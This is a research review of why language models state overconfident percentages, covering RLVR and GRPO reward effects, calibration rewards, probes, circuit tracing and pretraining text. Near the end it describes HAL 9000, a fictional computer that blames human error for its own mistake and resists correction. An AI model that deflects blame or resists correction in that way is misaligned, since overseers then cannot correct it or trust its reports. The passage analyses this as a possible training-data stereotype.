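The weak point of the argument is the link between benchmarks and models. Benchmark scores affect models indirectly, by influencing which models and training methods developers choose, and Kalai and colleagues do not measure how much overconfidence this selection causes. In RLVR, the same grading rule is the training reward, so its effect is easier to test.

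### Why maximizing accuracy concentrates probability

RLVR can also raise token probabilities and sampled confidence, even when nobody asks the model how sure it is. Consider a group of questions with two plausible answers, A and B. A is right on 60% of them, and the model can't tell which. If the model answers A with probability $\pi$, its expected reward is

$$0.6\,\pi+0.4\,(1-\pi)=0.4+0.2\,\pi$$

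The average reward is highest at $\pi=1$, when the model always answers A. It is then 0.60, compared with 0.52 for a calibrated model that gives A in 60% of its replies. Training therefore raises accuracy by 8 points and sampled confidence in A from 60% to 100%, although A is still right only 60% of the time. The pretraining loss would have been lowest with a probability of 60% for A.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) likewise notes that training for average reward can lead a model to put much of its probability on single outputs. Ma and colleagues go further, stating that without a term that rewards variety, every optimal model gives all its probability to one correct reply. Their proof shows only that such a model is among the optimal ones. If a question has several correct replies, a model that divides its probability among them earns the same reward, so a model can be optimal without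 collapsing onto one reply. A model that does put all its probability on replies it knows to be correct is not overconfident. The harm comes on questions where the model is unsure, as in the example with A and B.

### Confidence before and after RLVR

Ma and colleagues took Qwen3-8B, which had already been post-trained, and trained it further on mathematics problems with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). This widely used RLVR algorithm draws several replies to each question and compares each reply's reward with the group's average. On problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American competition, the model's mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The standard deviation of its confidence fell from about 0.08 to 0.03, so the model also distinguished less between problems. The part of ECE that comes from overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

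If all the miscalibration was overconfidence, these figures imply that accuracy rose by about 5 points while confidence rose by 10. The kind of confidence that rose is less clear. Ma and colleagues define token-based confidence as the product of a reply's token probabilities, but a long solution is unlikely to score 0.88 on that measure. A solution of 500 tokens, each with a probability of 0.999, would score 0.61. The 0.88 more likely refers to a short final answer or a stated percentage.

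Two other experiments measured stated confidence on questions like those in training and on different ones. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) applied RLVR directly to the base model Qwen2.5-7B, using HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics. The last column again estimates average confidence as accuracy plus ECE.

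| Model and test questions | Accuracy before and after | ECE before and after | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 40%, 63% | 0.53, 0.37 | 93%, 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, six other sets | 53%, 54% | 0.40, 0.46 | 93%, 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 59%, 64% | 0.34, 0.32 | 94%, 96% |
| Qwen3-8B, eight general sets | 45%, 44% | 0.47, 0.52 | 92%, 95% |

In both experiments, ECE fell on questions like those in training because accuracy rose more than confidence did. On other questions, accuracy hardly changed but confidence still rose, so calibration got worse. RLVR seems to have raised the models' confidence in general, while accuracy improved only on the subject they were trained on.

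Both models were already very overconfident before RLVR, so RLVR added only a few points to their calibration error. Afterward, Qwen2.5-7B was as overconfident as possible on HotpotQA. It had 63% accuracy, an ECE and a Brier score of 0.37, and an AUROC of 0.50, which match the results of a model that states 100% confidence in every answer.

How the models were asked for their confidence may explain part of this. Damani and colleagues instructed the base model to give a confidence score. For the RLVR model, they appended an unfinished sentence about its confidence to each reply and let the model complete it with a number. When they instead prompted the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty first, its ECE on the other six sets was 0.39, about the same as the base model's 0.40.

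On HotpotQA, the RLVR model's token probabilities also distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones better than its stated confidence did. The average token probability of its answers had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.50 (chance) for stated confidence, although these probabilities were also much too high. After training on mathematics, token probability did little better than chance on mathematics questions, with an AUROC of 0.52.

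### How dividing by the spread of rewards distorts confidence

GRPO can make a model overconfident even when the reward is a proper scoring rule. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, studied questions whose outcomes depend partly on chance, such as whether an experiment will show an effect. The model states a probability $\hat p$ that the event will happen. Its reward is $\ln\hat p$ if the event happens and $\ln(1-\hat p)$ if it doesn't, so it maximizes its expected reward by stating the true probability.

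The three algorithms differ in how they measure whether a reply did better than expected. PPO subtracts a learned estimate of the reward from the actual reward. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other replies to the same question. GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation, and this division causes the overconfidence.

Suppose an event has a true probability of 80%, and the model gives estimates of 70%, 80% and 90% in three replies. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.36, −0.22 and −0.11, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If it doesn't, they are −1.20, −1.61 and −2.30, with a standard deviation of 0.45. Dividing by the standard deviation overweights updates after the event happens by a factor of about 4.4, relative to updates after it doesn't. The event already happens four times as often as not, so the model trains as if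 it happened about 95% of the time.

The table shows the average update for each reply over both outcomes. A positive number makes the reply more likely.

| Stated probability | Without division | With division |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.002 | −0.78 |
| 80% | +0.023 | +0.08 |
| 90% | −0.021 | +0.70 |

Training favors the true value of 80% without the division, but strongly favors 90% with it. As the model states higher probabilities, the two standard deviations grow further apart, which strengthens the bias. For events with a probability below 50%, the same process pushes the stated probability towards zero. The bias is small at first if the model's predictions are evenly spread, because the two standard deviations are then about equal.

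Bereket and Leskovec tested this on simulated data and on a large gene-editing experiment. In the simulation, a minimal model had to predict the probability of an event in each of 20 categories. With GRPO, its predictions always ended at one of the two most extreme values available, 1% or 99%. In the gene-editing test, Qwen3-4B predicted whether disabling one gene would strongly affect a cell's activity.

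| Algorithm | ECE, simulation | ECE, gene editing | AUROC, gene editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

All four had nearly the same accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a prediction falls. The two versions of GRPO differ only in the division, so comparing them gives strong evidence about its effect.

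But the result doesn't carry over directly to ordinary RLVR, because the imbalance between outcomes disappears when rewards are 0 and 1. If a group of replies splits 80/20 between two answers, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.4 whichever answer is correct, so dividing by it favors neither answer.

Calibration can also worsen without the division. In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) removed the division from GRPO and trained models on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards. As accuracy rose, the model became steadily worse at giving correct replies higher token probabilities than incorrect replies to the same question.

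Their explanation is that GRPO's updates depend only on the rewards. A correct reply gets the same push whether the model already strongly prefers it to an incorrect one or wrongly ranks it lower. Training can therefore keep raising the probabilities of easy, already well-ranked replies, which sharpens the model's predictions for right and wrong replies alike. When they replaced these updates with ones that are larger for badly ranked pairs, the ranking improved by up to 15%, and accuracy was similar to GRPO's or better.

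### Adding a Brier term to the reward

If the absence of a charge for false certainty matters, adding one should help. In the method of Damani and colleagues, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model gives an answer and a confidence $c$ from 0 to 1. With $z=1$ for a correct answer and $z=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=z-(c-z)^2$$

The subtracted term is the Brier score. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

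$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p-p(1-c)^2-(1-p)c^2=p^2-(c-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when $c=p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. For a guess with a 30% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.09 if the model states 30% confidence and −0.40 if it states 100%.

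RLCR still gives the model a reason to guess, because answering "I don't know" with zero confidence earns 0, which is less than 0.09. The model learns to report its confidence in a guess accurately, whereas the penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose would teach it when to abstain.

Some proper scoring rules would let a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest guess. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, a guess with a 30% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 30% would earn −0.31 on average, while an answer the model knows is wrong would earn 0 if the model stated zero confidence. Damani and colleagues avoid this problem because the Brier penalty can never exceed the 1 point for a correct answer.

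The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR on HotpotQA questions, after removing one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. The missing information gave good reason for uncertainty. They ran a separate experiment on mathematics.

| Test and training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
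| Six other sets, RLVR | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other sets, RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics, RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

RLCR improved discrimination as well as calibration, so the model did more than lower all its confidence scores. Changing the reward helped more than changing the prompt. Asking the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without that analysis. The RLCR model's calibration error on unfamiliar questions was still substantial, at 0.21.

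Researchers disagree about whether the extra term lowers accuracy. Ma and colleagues found that RLCR made Qwen3-8B less accurate than ordinary GRPO did. But when Wang, Luo and colleagues tested the same model on mathematics, RLCR was slightly more accurate than RLVR, at 65.3% compared with 64.2%. Ma and colleagues' own method rewards the solution tokens and the confidence-score tokens separately, so that adjusting one doesn't affect the other. It reduced average ECE from 0.435 to 0.128 while matching GRPO's accuracy.

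Some later methods train other measures of confidence instead of the stated number. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a reward for sampled confidence that gives correct replies more when they agree with the other replies to the question, and incorrect replies more when they disagree. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that, in practice, models state only a handful of different confidence values. Its method has the model compute a confidence score directly instead of writing one, so training can adjust the score by gradient descent.

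### Starting from a narrow range of percentages

One reason for this collapse is that reinforcement learning can only reward percentages that the model states. Wang, Luo and colleagues drew ten replies per mathematics question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and Olmo 3 7B before any calibration training. Fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 50%, and the percentages clustered at a few high values even when the answers were wrong.

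They show that training pushes the model towards or away from stating a percentage in proportion to how often the model already states it. Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model states 95% in 99 replies out of 100 and 40% in the other. The Brier term clearly favors 40%, but the push towards it is about 19 times weaker than if the model stated it in a quarter of its replies. If the model never stated 40%, there would be no push towards it.

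Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered its ECE, but the model still used few distinct percentages. Its accuracy was 39 points lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, yet its mean confidence was only about 10 points lower. The researchers report that AUROC didn't improve during training, but in their benchmark averages for mathematics it rose from 0.72 to 0.82.

To widen the range, they added supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. For each question, they drew 50 replies and gave each one a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the reply's own score of 0 or 1. They then trained on equal numbers of replies for each target value. The model learned to state low confidence after wrong answers, but it learned reasoning only from correct ones.

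| Training of Qwen3-8B | ECE, mathematics | ECE, general questions | AUROC, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| RLCR only | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Fine-tuning, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

The broader start also reduced ECE for four other calibration rewards. But the narrow start may not be the only reason that RLCR alone left the model overconfident. The GRPO formula that Wang, Luo and colleagues give divides by the standard deviation, a step that Damani and colleagues removed. When all the replies to a question are correct, high confidence percentages have similar Brier penalties, and the division magnifies the small differences between those penalties. This could push confidence up in the same way as in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments.

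### What a successful repair says about the cause

The comparison between RLVR and RLCR shows that a model states its confidence more accurately when the reward depends on that accuracy, so the overconfidence was not simply a result of the model lacking information about its errors. But the comparison doesn't show that right-or-wrong rewards created the overconfidence, because the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, already had an implied average confidence of 93% before any reinforcement learning.

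A method can also reduce overconfidence without reversing what caused it. Fine-tuning on better confidence targets reduced ECE on mathematics as much as RLCR did, but this doesn't mean that the model was overconfident because it lacked such fine-tuning. Damani and colleagues got an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA by training a second model to predict when the RLVR model was right, leaving the RLVR model unchanged. The comparisons of models before and after RLVR are better evidence about the cause, and they suggest that RLVR adds to existing overconfidence and does little to correct it.

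### Reasoning models that state confidence better

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the stated confidence of reasoning models, which write long solutions before answering, was usually better calibrated than that of non-reasoning assistants, even though RLVR is a standard way to train reasoning models and might be expected to make them more overconfident. The study compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning assistants from the same families on six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

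Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain the difference. On a set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than its counterpart GLM-4, but its ECE was lower (0.21 compared with 0.25) and its AUROC higher (0.72 compared with 0.64).

Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to how the models reason in writing, such as by trying alternatives and rechecking steps. When they stopped the reasoning early and asked for a confidence score, they found that calibration improved steadily as the reasoning went on. Non-reasoning models showed no such trend. Removing the alternatives and corrections from the reasoning made calibration significantly worse. Non-reasoning models also became better calibrated when the prompt contained examples of this kind of reasoning.

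These results concern finished models, so they don't isolate the effect of RLVR. One of the six, R1-Distill-Qwen, learned its style by imitating text from another reasoning model, and its ECE on trivia questions was 0.04, compared with 0.13 for its counterpart. The comparison that comes closest to holding the weights fixed uses Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without long reasoning. Yoon and colleagues report much better calibration with long reasoning, but their tables list exactly the same figures for this mode as for QwQ, a different model, so the size of the gain needs checking.

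Long reasoning may therefore offset some of the harm from a right-or-wrong reward by giving a model more chances to notice a mistake. Short replies could also explain why Damani and colleagues saw such extreme confidence after RLVR. Their model's replies on HotpotQA averaged only 92 tokens, which left little room to try alternatives or check steps.

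## Why models asked for a percentage mostly answer between 80 and 100

Language models usually give a high, round percentage when asked how confident they are in an answer. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested five models on eight sets of questions, from arithmetic to law, and asked for an answer and a confidence level in the same reply. Most of the confidence levels were multiples of five between 80% and 100%. The table shows averages over the eight sets.

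| Model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4 | 0.18 | 0.63 |

More capable models had lower calibration errors, but even GPT-4's percentages separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. At the extreme, GPT-3's scores on a set of object-counting questions (an ECE of 0.52 and an AUROC of 0.50) are what one would expect from a model that states 100% every time and is right 48% of the time.

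A model can become better calibrated by getting more answers right, even if its stated confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.31 on grade-school math when it answered directly. When Xiong and colleagues had it write out its reasoning, its accuracy rose to 93.6% and its ECE fell to 0.064, although it stated 100% confidence in every answer.

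### When stated confidence is the better measure

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) reached a more favorable conclusion about five assistants trained with RLHF. It found that the confidence these models stated was often better calibrated than their own probabilities, which it estimated by drawing ten answers to each question and counting how many agreed with the most common one. It relied on sampling because many developers don't disclose token probabilities.

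On trivia questions, stated confidence had the lower ECE for all five models. The results were more mixed on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. For the last column of the table, the researchers asked the models for four guesses with a probability for each, then used the most probable guess.

| Model, ECE on SciQ | Sampled confidence | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
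| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

Tian and colleagues describe their ECE as an average of squared gaps, so these figures may not be comparable with those from other studies.

These results are compatible with those of Xiong and colleagues, because stated confidence can be much too high and still be more accurate than sampled confidence. Preference training concentrates a model's probability on one answer, so an assistant may repeat the same mistake in all ten samples. A stated confidence of 90% is then closer to the truth than a sampled confidence of 100%. The size of the error also depends on the questions. Habitually saying 90% causes little error on trivia that a model mostly gets right, but on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about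 common misconceptions, the ECE of single stated guesses ranged from 0.35 to 0.44.

The prompt made the largest difference. A model that lists four guesses has to leave some probability for the alternatives, which lowers the figure for its top guess. But asking for four guesses mostly corrected the overall level of confidence. Tian and colleagues also measured how accurate the remaining answers were as they discarded the least confident ones. On SciQ, asking for four guesses instead of one improved this measure little or not at all, and made it worse for GPT-4 and Claude 2.

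Asking for words instead of numbers led to a similar result. ChatGPT chose from phrases such as "Likely" and "Almost certain", which the researchers converted to probabilities using a survey of 123 people. Its ECE on SciQ was 0.166. ECE fell to 0.064 when they instead set each phrase's probability to the accuracy of the answers given with that phrase on a separate set of questions. Much of the error therefore came from the probabilities people attach to these phrases.

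Agreement among sampled answers is a better measure of confidence when wrong answers vary. Xiong and colleagues sampled five replies with written reasoning from GPT-3.5 and measured how often they agreed. Over five sets of questions, this measure had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.56 for the percentage stated in a single reply. On grade-school mathematics, the figures were 0.93 and 0.55. Wrong calculations rarely produce the same answer, but a model that has learned a false fact may repeat it every time.

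### Newer models

There is little public evidence on the latest frontier models, because developers rarely include calibration results in their reports. ConfidenceBench found poor Brier scores for several leading models, but these scores don't show which percentages the models stated. The old pattern persists in smaller open models. The three that Wang, Luo and colleagues tested on mathematics rarely stated a confidence below 50%.

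Gemma 3 4B is an extreme case. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that the model stated near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions, of which 57% were right. The paper also cites earlier work by the same author in which the stated confidence of seven frontier models failed a test of whether it was informative.

Gemma 3 27B, a larger model from the same family, did much better. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) had the model choose among several named confidence levels, mainly for trivia answers. It favored the higher levels but also used the lower ones, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71. The two tests used different prompts, so the improvement may come from the wording as well as the model's size.

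Calibration error on very difficult exams is a poor measure of progress, because it also falls when a newer model gets more answers right but states the same high confidence as the older one.

### Certainty and percentages in pretraining text

Xiong and colleagues suggest that models state high, round percentages because they imitate people. They cite *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023), in which Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto searched the Pile, a public collection of pretraining text, for expressions of confidence. The table shows how often these expressions occur in the Pile's posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

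| Expressions per million words | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty, such as "I'm sure" | 280 | 104 |
| Uncertainty, such as "Maybe it's" | 222 | 436 |

People who answered questions expressed uncertainty about four times as often as certainty. A model that imitated them would hedge a lot, so these counts don't explain an overconfident tone. They fit the earlier observation that base GPT-3 expressed more doubt than certainty, and that this reversed after RLHF.

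The counts are only a rough guide to what people believed. Zhou and colleagues read a sample of the posts and found that answerers often wrote "I think" to be polite, as in "I think you meant to write". People asking questions often wrote "I'm sure" while admitting ignorance, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error". The counts also omit plain statements, which contain no such phrase but may sound certain to a reader.

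The evidence that models imitate their training text is stronger for percentages. In a million samples from the Pile, multiples of five were far more common than other values, with large spikes at 50%, 95% and 100%. Imitation could explain why models choose round numbers, but not why they choose high ones, because models seldom answer 50% even though it is also very common in the text.

Many of these percentages come from computer code, product descriptions and phrases such as "95% confidence interval", and have nothing to do with belief. Even "100%" rarely expresses full confidence. Zhou and colleagues read 100 uses of it in Stack Exchange posts, excluding code, and found only 3 in which the writer claimed to be completely certain. The writer negated it in 44, and half of those expressed doubt, as in "I'm not 100% sure".

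Counting the percentages that people attach to their own answers would be a better test. These may well be high, because someone who is only 20% sure of an answer has little reason to post it. If so, a model could learn from ordinary text that a percentage following an answer is usually high.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3 had learned to connect such percentages with accuracy. They put the percentage before the answer, in prompts such as "I'm 90% sure it's", and let the model continue. With the 90% prompt, only 57% of its answers to trivia questions were right. Accuracy usually peaked when the stated percentage was between 70% and 90%, then fell at 100%. The model had therefore learned some connection between the percentage and accuracy, but the percentages were badly calibrated, with expected calibration errors from 0.30 to 0.50.

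### Tracing stated confidence to training examples

In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) looked for the training examples that lead a model to state its confidence. They mainly used earlier Olmo models, because the data for every training stage are public.

The researchers had a model answer a question and give the probability that its answer was correct. They then searched the training data for ten examples that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a probability and the model's reply to it. If the model's confidence rests on knowledge of the subject, the first ten should influence the stated probability more than the other ten.

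To estimate influence, Xia and colleagues compared gradients. The gradient of the loss on a text gives the direction in which training on that text would change the model. If the gradients for a training example $d$ and the test exchange $x$ point the same way, training on the example should also make the exchange more probable. The influence score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\psi(d,x)=\frac{\nabla\ell(d)\cdot\nabla\ell(x)}{\|\nabla\ell(d)\|\,\|\nabla\ell(x)\|}$$

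The researchers then paired each content example with each confidence example for the same question and noted which had the higher score. Their main result is the number of pairs in which the content example scored higher, divided by the number in which the confidence example did. A ratio below 1 means that generic text about confidence usually had more influence. The last column converts the combined ratio into the share of pairs in which the content example scored higher.

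| Model | Pretraining data | Post-training data | Both | Pairs won by content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 44% |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 | 59% |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 54% |

Xia and colleagues conclude that OLMo2-13B may imitate the language of confidence instead of relying on relevant knowledge. They suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to superficial patterns, but only one of the three models is larger than the other two. The shares are also fairly close to 50%, so both kinds of example mattered in every model.

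A more serious problem is that the score compares each training example with the whole exchange, including the question, the answer and the request, and the stated confidence is only a few tokens of that. When the researchers left out the stated confidence, the combined ratios barely changed, at 0.75, 1.41 and 1.17. The researchers take this as evidence that the method is robust. But it also means that the ratios show which texts resemble the whole exchange in their effect on the model, not why a model wrote 0.9 instead of 0.5.

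The search matches words, so it can miss relevant texts that use different words and return irrelevant ones that contain "confidence". Ten examples are also a tiny part of the training data, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that scores for individual examples are noisy. For OLMo2-13B, the content examples had a higher average score than the confidence examples, even though the confidence examples scored higher in more pairs.

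Later training with DPO or RLVR raised the ratio for OLMo-7B and a Llama model, and lowered it for the two OLMo 2 models. The ratio rarely crossed 1, which Xia and colleagues read as a hint that pretraining determines which kind of example dominates. Given what the score measures, this is weak evidence that pretraining sets the level of stated confidence.

### Signals of correctness inside the model

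A model could state uninformative percentages because it has no information about its errors, or because it has the information but doesn't express it. Researchers can check for this information by training a linear probe, which uses a weighted sum of the model's activations (the numbers it computes for each token at each layer) to predict whether an answer is right. If the probe can predict this, the activations contain the information.

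Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, had the base model Qwen2.5-7B answer each question 50 times and recorded the share of right answers. A probe predicted this share with a correlation of 0.80, even though the prompt never mentioned confidence. In Gemma 3 4B, the best probe in *Distilling Self-Consistency* had an AUROC of 0.84 on trivia, compared with 0.55 for the model's stated confidence. Even the entropy of the answer's first token, which needs no training, had an AUROC of 0.70.

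These comparisons favor the probe because researchers train it on an answer key. A successful probe shows that the model contains the information, but not that the model could use it without similar training.

Miao and Ungar trained another probe to predict the percentage the model would state. The weights of the two probes were almost perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer. They conclude that the model represents its chance of being right separately from the confidence it expresses, and fails to connect the two.

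Two signals can still be related when their probes have perpendicular weights. If two activations always rise and fall together, a probe that reads only the first and a probe that reads only the second will have perpendicular weights, but their predictions will always agree. Miao and Ungar found some alignment in another comparison. They took the difference between average activations at high and low stated confidence, and the same difference for accuracy. The cosine between the two reached 0.26 when the model only had to rate its confidence. It fell as low as −0.63, although at a different layer, when the model had to solve the problem and rate itself in one reply.

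Behavioral evidence suggests that models express more doubt when their token probabilities are low, but that a single expression of certainty is a weak indicator of token probability. Ni and colleagues compared token probability with the words "certain" and "uncertain" question by question, over four models and three sets of questions, and found correlations between 0.13 and 0.38. When they sorted the questions into ten groups by token probability and compared the group averages, the correlation was at least 0.75 in six of eight tests.

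Kumaran and colleagues give the best evidence that stated confidence can depend on a real assessment of the answer. They traced how Gemma 3 27B produces its stated confidence. The model seems to assess its answer by the time it reaches the line break after the answer, before any request for confidence appears. It stores the assessment at that line break and retrieves it when stating its confidence.

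In one experiment, Kumaran and colleagues copied the activations at that line break from a question where the model had stated low confidence to one where it had stated high confidence. The model's stated confidence on the second question fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Copying from another high-confidence question had much less effect. The stored activations also predicted stated confidence better than token probabilities alone, so stated confidence reflects more than how probable the model's words were. Kumaran and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemma, but they also report evidence for the same process in two models from other developers.

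*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tested whether models detect that a chain of reasoning rests on corrupted input. Their stated confidence worked like a yes-or-no check on whether the output looked plausible. Such a check could be enough for short trivia answers but miss an error several steps back in a calculation.

### Components that push confidence up

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) searched two small assistant models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B, for the parts that produce high stated confidence in wrong answers. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the correct one and asked for the rating again. They kept the cases where this sharply lowered confidence and traced which connections inside the model accounted for the difference.

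Removing the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, reduced the preference for high ratings by 74% to 79%. In Qwen2.5-3B, eight of the ten most important components for one set of questions were also in the top ten for both other sets, which suggests that the mechanism doesn't depend on the subject.

Zhao and colleagues then changed the activations of the ten most important components while the model stated its confidence. They either replaced them with a fixed average or shifted them away from the direction associated with high confidence. The table shows the results on PopQA, with the shift at the strength that gave the best Brier score.

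| Model and change | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, unchanged | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, average | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, shift | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, unchanged | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, average | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, shift | 0.06 | 0.15 |

The ECE of 0.02 probably overstates how much the model improved. A model that was right on 20% of questions and gave 20% confidence for every answer would have a Brier score of 0.16, the same as Llama with averaged activations. Averaging may therefore have lowered confidence in every answer without better separating right answers from wrong ones. On MMLU, averaging reduced Llama's ECE by only 3%. The gentler shift worked better there, and its lower Brier score on PopQA suggests it kept more information about individual answers.

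The researchers' choice of cases also makes it harder to tell what these components do. If a model has wrongly learned that Rome is the capital of France, it will reasonably have less confidence in "Paris" than in "Rome", so its confidence will drop when someone inserts the correct answer, just as in the selected cases. Some of the components may therefore express ordinary confidence in whatever the model has learned. Zhao and colleagues' control tests fit this reading, since the components responded to the given answer largely regardless of whether it was correct.

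### Where the high percentages come from

A weak link between internal signals and stated confidence can explain why the percentages vary so little, but not why they are high. If a model could not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, it would get the best Brier score by stating its overall accuracy every time. For GPT-3 on the object-counting questions, that would have been about 48%, but it stated 100%.

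If pretraining text were the source of these high percentages, base models should state them too. Miao and Ungar's results suggest that they often don't. Miao and Ungar asked base models how confident they were of answering a question correctly, without having them answer it. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B averaged between 45% and 52% in one set of results and between 19% and 24% in another, while the assistant version averaged 88%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the base version averaged between 59% and 67%, and the assistant version 88%. The two sets of Llama results should agree where they cover the same questions, and Miao and Ungar don't explain why they differ, but both are far below the assistant version's average.

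Base models can still state high percentages under other prompts, as the base version of Qwen2.5-7B did when Damani and colleagues asked it for both an answer and a confidence level. People may usually attach percentages to answers they believe, and a base model could learn this from their text. An average near 50% may also just mean that the base model responded poorly to the request.

Post-training seems to make models give high percentages much more consistently. Reward models that favor high confidence scores are one likely cause, and fine-tuning on examples can have the same effect. In the planned experiment in *Distilling Self-Consistency*, Gemma 3 4B was trained on 1,107 questions that it usually answered correctly, nearly all with a target confidence of 95%. Afterwards it stated near-maximum confidence in 98.4% of its answers, and its AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51.

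A follow-up run added 893 questions that the model usually got wrong and paired them with low target percentages. The model's AUROC rose to 0.77. It now answered either 5% or 95% in almost every case, and was right on 22% of the questions where it gave 5% and 77% of those where it gave 95%. When the researcher shuffled the targets among the questions, AUROC stayed at chance, so the improvement came from matching confidence to accuracy, not from practice with the format. The follow-up was not part of the original plan, and the model's accuracy on trivia fell by 7.5 points, but the result suggests that the link is weak partly because ordinary training rarely calls for low answers.

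For the models in these studies, the round numbers most likely come from pretraining text, but post-training probably does more than pretraining to make those numbers high. How much more depends on the prompt used for the base model. Zhao and colleagues propose testing this more directly by tracing the components that raise stated confidence through the base, fine-tuned and preference-trained versions of one model. If these components already raise stated confidence in the base model, pretraining would account for more of the effect.

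## How much fictional machines could contribute

Pretraining text includes many stories about intelligent machines, and post-training teaches a model to call itself an AI. The model may then talk like the AIs in those stories, which often sound certain. If so, pretraining would contribute to overconfidence that appears only after post-training, because the stories would have little effect until the model began to speak as an AI.

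No published experiment seems to test directly how much fictional machines contribute to overconfidence in language models. Such a test would change the fiction about machines in a model's pretraining text, or have the model play a machine, and then measure its calibration. Experiments on related questions suggest that an effect is possible but probably limited.

### Infallible computers and exact odds

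In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer HAL 9000 claims that no computer of its series has ever made a mistake. HAL later predicts that a part of the ship's antenna system will fail. When the crew find nothing wrong with the part, HAL blames human error. In *The Empire Strikes Back* (1980), the robot C-3PO warns a pilot that the odds against getting through an asteroid field are about 3,720 to 1, or a 0.03% chance of success, but the ship gets through.

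These characters represent two stereotypes that would affect a model differently. A model that imitated HAL would state 100% confidence in almost everything, avoid hedging and resist correction. Its stated confidence would be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, because both would get the same percentage.

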